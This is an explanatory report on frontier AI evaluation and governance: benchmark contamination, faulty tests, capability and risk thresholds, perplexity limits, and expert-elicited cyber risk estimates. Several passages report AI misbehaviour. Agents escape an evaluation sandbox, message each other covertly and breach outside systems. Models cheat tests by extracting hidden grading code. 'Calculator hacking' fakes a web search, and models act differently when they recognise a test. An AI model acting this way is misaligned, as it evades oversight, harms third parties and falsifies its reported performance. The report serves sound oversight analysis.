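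OpenAI relied on a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, to contain the models. In a safety case, the claim would be that the evaluation is acceptably safe because the agents cannot act outside the sandbox. The evidence would be that OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox. The agents escaped anyway and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems.

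The claim depended on several assumptions, and at least three were false. One was that the sandbox had no serious flaws, but the agents found some that nobody had known about. Another was that each agent worked alone, but the agents had found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, so one agent's discovery became available to many. Ziosi and colleagues had noted that most assessments examine isolated models and that tests of interacting agents remain underdeveloped.

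The remaining assumption was that staff would notice trouble and stop it. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI was not using its tools for monitoring models' written reasoning on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

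The choice of tasks also played a part. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An agent that could not solve a task as intended looked for an answer elsewhere.

OpenAI later built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during such tasks. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT service. A developer that measured the rate only under those conditions could therefore underestimate the rate in its own laboratory by the same factor.

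OpenAI worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of the incident. It also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the analysis to the events of 7 to 13 July. The warning signs in May and June fall outside those dates.

### Training towards the test

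Developers use test scores to choose between versions of a model, and public test questions end up in training data. Either can raise a score without a matching rise in the ability the test is supposed to measure.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. A model receives a description of a fault and must repair it, and hidden tests check the repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using one model to probe three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for knowledge of the answers. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem's wording for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not mention,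 and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

Training can also reward cheating directly. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face incident, it found a growing number of attempts to find hidden files or the code that graded the task. Some attempts earned rewards, which made similar behaviour more likely later.

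In one 2026 evaluation, a model cheated so often that its result depended mostly on how the evaluators scored the cheating. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic software. For example, the model exploited faults in the test environment and extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

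Suppose a regulator required stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon of 40 hours or more. This threshold is hypothetical, but the estimates in the table come from METR.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Verdict at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
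| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Above |

Under the usual rule, the model falls below the threshold, but the interval extends to exactly 40 hours. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the resulting interval is nearly useless. METR does not consider any of the figures robust. It adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might get different figures from the same tasks.

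How to score a model that cheats on a test depends on the risk the threshold is meant to limit. Cheating should count as failure if the concern is how much honest engineering work the model can do. But if the concern is what the model could achieve by any available means, finding the hidden answers shows a relevant ability, although not the one the task was designed to measure. A regulator would have to choose the scoring rule when writing the threshold, before anyone knew which choice favoured the developer.

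METR still judged that the model did not meet OpenAI's "critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, citing other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The measurement METR had set out to make contributed little to this judgment. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, though METR reports that the company's review changed none of them.

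METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so open, because a developer able to catch it would probably catch more serious misbehaviour too. METR would be more worried by a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. A better score on a test of misbehaviour could therefore reflect better concealment.

### Faulty questions

A test can contain faulty problems. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, chosen because one of its models had not solved them consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4%. Many had hidden tests that rejected correct repairs, for instance by requiring a function name that the description never mentioned. About 82 problems were faulty, or 16% of the whole set. If nobody could solve these without already knowing the answers, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best model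 at the time scored 80.9%, which left little room for real improvement, and a model that had memorized the answers could score above 84%.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this set too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review, checked by a researcher, found 200 broken tasks and that experienced engineers found 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

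According to the two counts, between 66% and 73% of the tasks are sound. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed broken tasks making up at least 8% to 14% of the set. Some broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete repair could pass, and others had tests so strict that a correct repair could fail. These errors can partly cancel in the total score, but they can't be relied on to do so.

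Mathematics tests have also contained errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, corrected 135 problems in its FrontierMath benchmark and removed 12 more. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, although expert mathematicians had written and vetted them. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the corrected version showed a significant increase in AI mathematical ability. In a benchmark of dangerous knowledge, a wrong answer key could keep a model's score below a threshold that its actual ability exceeds.

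### Three gaps, and what more trials can do

A test result can understate the risk in use because nobody knows how often a known failure occurs, because nobody knows that the failure exists, or because the failure depends on the test itself. Running more trials works well only for the first problem, and only if the trials resemble use.

Williams and colleagues showed that developers can get much closer to such trials. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the reply for specified kinds of misbehaviour. They compared the forecast rates of misbehaviour with the actual rates after release, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in all. Across 60 comparisons, the two rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

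They also compared the method with OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had previously caused trouble. When both gave a forecast and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the new method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual test. This is strong evidence that realistic tests can predict behaviour in use.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are probably much more common than others in every model, and a forecast of no change would reflect those differences too. For GPT-5.4, the method beat a forecast of no change in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It did best where rates had changed substantially, which is where a developer most needs a forecast. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser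 as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2.

Repeating existing tests does not reveal a failure nobody knows about, because no grader is checking for it. Larger samples of realistic use can help if someone also examines them for surprises. Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. This is only one success, and the failure was fairly common. OpenAI found other failures in its long-running model through a limited release, in which a few employees used the model under supervision. Once a developer has seen a failure, it can write a test for it and measure how often it occurs.

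Running more trials can hide a failure that depends on the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real uses but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. It would misbehave in about 1 in 10,000 tests. A million tests would give a precise estimate of that rate, but the rate in real use would be a hundred times higher. The faulty answer keys and METR's scoring problem are similar, because repeating the same questions under the same rules would reproduce the same error.

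The evaluators have to change the test instead, and some changes have worked. On three measures of evaluation awareness, the rates in Williams and colleagues' simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones. Tasks that involve tools are harder to imitate, because an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems. The researchers used a language model to simulate the tools, and gave it the original task record, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When another model had to pick the real record from a real and a simulated one, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The rate was 11.6% when the simulator had none of those aids.

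More realistic tests would also have removed most of the error on calculator hacking. When Williams and colleagues separated the sources of error for GPT-5.4, they found that a perfect copy of the production environment would have reduced their largest error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5.

Outside evaluators usually cannot see private conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, which is still accurate enough for a rough check of a developer's published forecast.

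These forecasts cover only failures common enough to appear in a sample, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. If a new model has abilities or tools its predecessors lacked, the old conversations may also contain no request that would trigger a given failure.

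## The thresholds and risk levels used for frontier AI

A test score affects a model's release only if someone has decided which result should change the decision. For frontier AI, legislators and developers have set thresholds for the computing that goes into a model, its general ability, its ability to do particular dangerous things, and the harm it could cause. Computing is the easiest of these to measure, but it is only loosely related to danger. Harm is closely related to danger, but nobody can measure it in advance, even when a law defines exactly what counts as a catastrophe.

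### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of models above that same threshold to report to the federal government, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

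Engineers estimate the total by multiplying a model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) by the tokens it trains on, and then by six. Tokens are words or pieces of words. An invented model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would use

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵

operations, which puts it inside the EU's rule and outside California's.

These thresholds determine which developers have extra duties, not whether a model is safe. In the EU, a developer above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below it. Compute identifies the relevant developers tolerably well, but the ability that a given amount of compute can produce changes over time. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year (an invented rate), after three years a developer could build with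 10²⁵ operations what had once taken 8 × 10²⁵. The law would then miss models more capable than the ones it was written to cover.

### Perplexity as a common limit

A measure of what training has achieved should drift less than a count of operations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. He argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large amount of data, and that later techniques mainly make use of that intelligence. He therefore wants developers to compare how well their models predict data.

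Before each token in a test text, a language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity summarises the probabilities it gave to the tokens that did come next. If these were p₁ to p_N, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N,

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The log-perplexity is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had faced four equally likely choices each time. Better predictions give lower values.

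OpenAI published its models' log-perplexities on internal code that it had kept out of training. The Free Press Journal lists the main ones. The third and fourth columns below follow from the second if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
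| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Answers to long-standing questions in mathematics |
| Models to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki thinks AI could help produce fundamental advances in training "as soon as 2027", and that these could outpace improvements in methods for monitoring models. Under his proposal, developers would commit not to go below an agreed perplexity value until monitoring reached a concrete milestone. One candidate is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he named no first limit and no date. According to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he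 also did not specify what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it.

### What perplexity leaves out

Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces. The first is that developers use different test data and train on different mixtures. They also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score even when the predictions are equally good. If a model's log-probabilities for a passage add up to −200, a tokenizer that splits the passage into 250 tokens gives a log-perplexity of 0.8, while one that splits it into 200 gives 1.0. Dividing by the passage's length in bytes instead removes this difference.

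Microsoft avoided the problem by using OpenAI's test data and the same tokenizer. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base model, about the same as for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He called his access to the data a special case and suggested that other developers might need the per-byte measure and new test sets. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's values because the test data is private code. Publishing the code would fix that but would let developers train on it, as they have on public programming benchmarks. A trusted third party could hold a secret test set, but nobody has arranged this.

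Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. Pachocki defends using it because new abilities have appeared as it fell, but he concedes that nobody could easily have foreseen which abilities would appear at which perplexity. He expects more new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. This makes it hard to choose a limit. The British authorities who set aviation's limit could start from a record of accidents, but for perplexity there are only a few models and the abilities that someone noticed in them afterwards.

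The measure misses any improvement made after the initial training on text. For example, reasoning step by step before answering makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score might therefore have detected almost none of the progress that came with reasoning models. The graph shows steep improvement again only from GPT-5.3 onwards.

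Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible value, because some of what comes next in any text is unpredictable. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error if that floor were 0.60, but only about a sixth if it were 0.30. Pachocki expects gains in perplexity to shrink near the floor while each small gain brings a larger leap in ability, so evenly spaced limits on the scale would not mark equal increases in danger.

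Google DeepMind researchers add, according to PYMNTS, that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy. Suppose two models each predict ten tokens. The first gives the right token a probability of 0.6 every time, so its top choice is always right, and its log-perplexity is 0.51. The second gives the right token a probability of 0.99 nine times and 0.05 once. It gets one token wrong but has a better score of 0.31, because its higher confidence on the other nine lowers the average more than the error raises it.

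Other objections concern how much OpenAI's graph shows. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies catastrophic risk, suspects that its shape could be an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it held out only a small amount of data. He adds that mathematical ability and perplexity could have improved together without one causing the other, since nearly everything about the models was improving.

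### The response to the proposal

The proposal was still popular. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the essay the most important thing the company had published in a while. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to base limits on and urged other companies to publish theirs. A METR colleague who posts as Tenobrus was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure but preferred it to compute, because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Anthropic had not published its own values when Mowshowitz wrote. He thought legal restrictions after its stock-market listing might prevent it from publishing them before mid-December.

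Comparisons within one developer's family of models seem to be the best use for now. They need no common tokenizer, and a sudden fall would be a good reason to test a model more widely before using it. A limit that binds several companies needs much more agreement.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a follow-up, which Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) summarises. They proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and a rule that developers must demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Because models have become harder to monitor as they improve, OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on "monitorability". It still gave no number for the threshold or for how well a developer must be able to monitor the model, and it accepted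 that interpreting the standards would require judgement.

### Levels of dangerous ability

Developers' policies mostly use capability thresholds for specific dangers. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two, High and Critical. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open new ones. The framework requires adequate safeguards before deployment at either level, and also during development for a Critical model.

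OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with Californian and EU law, has three tiers. The upper two closely follow the High and Critical definitions.

| Danger | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Without human help, finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack |
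| Biological or chemical weapons | Gives novices meaningful help in making known threats | Helps experts develop highly dangerous new threats, or completes the whole production cycle without human help |
| Loss of control | Matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and can evade monitoring of its reasoning |

For biological and chemical threats, Tier 2 measures how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021. If OpenAI compared each model with its predecessor instead, a series of small improvements could eventually enable novices to make a weapon without any single model seeming to help much.

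Anthropic divides chemical and biological risks at a similar point. Its CB-1 threshold concerns help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones that could cause far worse catastrophes. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. It also sets lower alert thresholds on its tests, so that the company should get a warning before a model reaches a critical level.

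All of these definitions depend on words like "meaningful", "reasonably" and "novel", which a developer has to translate into test results. OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a new tier. It then considers attacks by human testers, expert opinion and sometimes outside evaluations, and makes "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". A high score does not establish that a model has crossed a threshold, though OpenAI says some tests can help show that it has not.

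That last claim is in tension with another in the same document. OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as only a lower bound on what a model can do, but ruling out that a model has reached a threshold requires an upper bound.

The loss-of-control tiers are also hard to test, because a model reaches Tier 2 partly by being able to evade detection. OpenAI could instruct a model to hide something and see whether the company's monitors notice, but a model that deliberately hid it badly would get too low a grade. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except those for risks related to AI self-improvement.

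The wording of a threshold can alone determine whether a model crosses it. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Both can be true because CB-2 requires help with novel weapons, not just significant help to capable people. But a reader who knew only that the model was below the threshold would probably think it less dangerous than Anthropic did.

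### From "cannot rule out" to a restricted release

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, is the first the company has placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, before the model's release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. Reuters reported that the company also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls.

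The admission of doubt therefore had consequences before OpenAI reached a conclusion. This is consistent with the governance framework, which says OpenAI sometimes treats a model as over a threshold when it cannot show that the model is below it. In February, OpenAI had also treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution.

On 1 September OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical. Two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations, and planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities. A Critical model can still be released because the grade describes what the model can do, while the decision to release it depended on whether OpenAI thought its safeguards were sufficient.

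The UK AI Security Institute later published test results for a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web, the model completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference supports OpenAI's view that Astra was more dangerous than its predecessor. The test did not measure how often the public version, with its filters on, would do the same.

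### "Very low" and "low"

Some risk grades are not based on a defined level of ability. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for Opus 5.5, which followed about two months later. Neither grade has a number attached, so the difference between them is Anthropic's judgement that the later model is riskier.

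Readers can't tell from the two words how much greater the risk is. Suppose the boundary were a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious incident each year. A rise of about a fifth, from 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 900, would change the grade, and so would a 500-fold rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200.

Anthropic could reasonably reply that any number would be a guess, and that a precise guess might mislead people more than a vague word. The change of grade is also informative, perhaps more so than either grade alone, because the same company rated both models within a few months. But that holds only if it applied the same standard each time, which is hard to check when nobody has written down where "very low" ends. (The arguments that Anthropic gives for such ratings are a separate matter from the scale.)

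### Fifty casualties or a billion dollars

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few causes, such as the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or evading its developer's control. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks, but they choose its capability thresholds themselves.

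OpenAI uses nearly the same figures in its governance framework, but counts only deaths, not serious injuries. Its Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold for severe harm, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The financial thresholds in the two definitions therefore differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The governance framework acknowledges that the definitions may differ, because one document is for legal compliance and the other describes OpenAI's own approach.

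California uses these figures to determine what a developer must assess, but a draft federal bill by Anthropic, which Politico published in October 2026, uses them to determine when the government may intervene. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and exceeded $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

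They set a minimum severity but describe the probability only with the words "foreseeable" and "imminent". Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a million deaths. That averages 1,000 deaths a year, twenty times the casualty figure, but a judge might well decide that the danger was not imminent. The bill would also exclude a model certain to cause a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each, since fraud is not on the list of causes. SB 53 would exclude most such cases too, because it counts only the damage from a single incident.

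The procedure would limit the power further. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that no other department or agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. Outside evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to Commerce. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

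Critics considered the draft worse than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July. Shakeel Hashim, writing for Transformer, objected that evaluators could certify themselves and that the government would find it much harder to block a model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic said the clause that overrides some state laws was not precise enough and promised to revise it. That revision would not affect the harm threshold.

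### Tiers and margins in the EU Code of Practice

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs it must say in advance how it will decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable. For the four main risks (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation), it must define measurable risk tiers that refer to a model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. The developer may add estimates of risk, but the Code does not require a limit on probability.

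The developer must then apply its criteria with a safety margin that allows for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that people might get around. The margin could be a number, like the guard band on a measurement. For example, if the threshold were 60% on a hacking test, and better elicitation had usually added up to 15 points to earlier models' scores, the developer could treat a score of 45% as crossing the threshold.

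OpenAI describes its margins differently. It gives the example of treating a model as over the threshold when it cannot rule that out. This puts the burden of proof in the right place, but how cautious it is depends on how much evidence OpenAI requires to rule that out. A company that required little evidence could follow the same rule with almost no margin.

OpenAI will not deploy a model if the residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", and it documents why the risk is acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that conclusion. But the tiers describe a model's ability before safeguards, and in its account of how it accepts risk, OpenAI gives no figure for how much risk may remain after them. Two reviewers could agree that a model was in Tier 2 and that its filters stopped 99% of attacks, and still have no shared criterion for deciding whether to release it.

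The tiers also have gaps. OpenAI has not set out a table of tiers for harmful manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory and prefers to monitor models after release. Its cyber scale stops at Tier 3, which is defined almost identically to Critical. This suggests that Astra's Critical abilities place it at Tier 3. If they do, OpenAI will need to add a higher tier to have one that Astra has not reached.

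### How outsiders have scored the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in older safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the frameworks set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or said at what level of AI ability the company would pause development.

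The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has experts grade companies on a broader set of indicators, covering their conduct as well as their documents. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind received a C. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of very advanced AI.

Stelling and colleagues' low scores measure the companies' written policies, not how dangerous the models are. A company could therefore gain points by promising things it later failed to do, and lose them by leaving good practice out of the document. The method also assumes that a framework should contain numerical limits on risk, which some developers would dispute. The most useful finding, which does not depend on the scoring weights, is that if a framework does not state at what point the company would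 pause, the company has made no promise to pause that it could break or that outsiders could enforce.

### Thresholds that move

Developers can also rewrite their own thresholds. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, had four grades, and OpenAI could deploy a model only if it was rated "medium" or lower after safeguards. The 2025 version dropped the two lowest grades and no longer tracked persuasion as a category of severe risk. OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

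Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic now relies on published roadmaps for its safety work and regular risk reports.

The risk from a given model does not fall because a competitor has a similar one. Yet under the new policy, two models with the same abilities and the same weak safeguards could lead to different decisions, depending on who else was close behind. A reader would have to know the state of the competition to work out what crossing the threshold meant. A serious argument for this approach is that if only the most careful company stops, less careful ones build the most capable models, and the total risk could rise.

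Both companies have since delayed frontier training anyway. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, and cites the competitive disadvantage as a reason for shared standards. Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next frontier model until January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls for legislation to cover risk assessment, testing and the pace of development, so that the rules apply to every company at once.

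One of the Anthropic CEO's proposals does not require measuring a model's abilities. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable successor. An inspector with access to the company's records could check this far more easily than a capability threshold, although the law would still have to define which models count as frontier models.

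## Estimating the probability of harm from an AI model

A capability threshold limits what a model can do, but harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, what they attempt and how good their targets' defences are. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, proposed limits on the probability and severity of harm, which they call risk thresholds. One of their examples caps how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a stated amount of damage.

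### The case for limiting risk directly

Risk thresholds can use the same unit for different dangers. A developer could set the same limit on expected deaths from hacking and from biological weapons, whereas separate capability thresholds for the two may allow very different risks without anyone noticing. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to see an estimate and then decide that it is acceptable. A risk threshold can also be more lenient when few people could or would misuse an ability. Koessler and colleagues observe that developers mostly ask whether an ability could cause great harm, and seldom how likely that is, so a capability threshold may be too strict in such cases.

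A numerical risk limit has to state which harms it covers and over what period. American regulators once limited the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast), then replaced these limits with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000. The total allowed risk hardly changed, but someone comparing only the numbers might think the new limit was three times looser. For AI, a limit on harm within 12 months would not cover harm from a weapon that takes several years to build.

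Koessler and colleagues thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. There is little data from past incidents, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about attackers and society's weak points. They therefore recommended using risk estimates mainly to set capability thresholds. A developer sets a risk threshold, then works out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed it, and makes that level the capability threshold. Day-to-day decisions depend mainly on the capability threshold, with the risk estimate as one consideration among several.

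Since then, researchers have produced numerical estimates for cyberattacks and epidemics. But the researchers who produced the most detailed cyber estimates advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Few developers have also published a numerical limit to compare the estimates with.

### How a quantitative risk model works

That team, led by the AI risk organisation SaferAI, describes its full method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The team first chose nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to state agencies spying on well-defended targets. In one, moderately skilled criminals attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

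They then split each scenario into four factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

To estimate an attack's chance of success, the researchers divided it into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics such as getting into a network, running malicious code and moving to other machines. An attack needs every step to succeed, so its chance of success is the product of the steps' probabilities, each estimated assuming the previous step succeeded. A hypothetical attack with three steps, with chances of 50%, 60% and 40%, would succeed 12% of the time. If AI added ten percentage points to each step's chance, the attack would succeed 21% of the time.

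The next step is to estimate each factor for attackers who use little or no AI. The researchers relied on published case studies and threat reports, which are incomplete because criminals rarely describe their failures and victims often keep quiet.

The study used benchmark results to estimate the effect of AI. It ranked the tasks in Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of hacking tasks, by difficulty. Experts were told the hardest task that a hypothetical model could solve, and they estimated each factor for attackers who had that model. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), acknowledges that a formula for converting scores directly into risk would be better, but there are no data to derive one from. The nuclear industry also uses expert judgement where data are missing.

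For each factor, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. The experts then discuss their reasons and answer again. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of yearly damage, which shows how uncertain the total is.

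### What the cyber studies found

In an earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) covered only one link, asking how likely a criminal group was to create and deploy working malware against a large company. Professional forecasters had put the chance at 25% without a language model. The experts raised it to 30–35% with the models of early 2025, and to 40–65% with a model that could solve the benchmark's hardest tasks.

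Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers discarded answers from two who had misread the question. The experts worked in two groups, whose estimates diverged. For a task that had taken the fastest human team about four hours, three members of one group settled on 55% to 60%, while a member of the other began at 35%. The first group thought many criminals have little technical skill, so a model that solved such tasks would help them a great deal. The second thought benchmark puzzles are tidy and isolated, while real malware involves many connected problems at once. Adding more puzzles to the benchmark would not resolve this disagreement. The researchers recommend tests closer to the real activity, such as trials that compare people working with and without a model.

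For the larger study, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The ransomware scenario alone required up to 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and a reason. The experts agreed fairly well on probabilities but much less on quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. One gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Experts should have given wider ranges when their answers were far from the average. Some did, but for others the width of the range had almost no relationship to the distance from the average.

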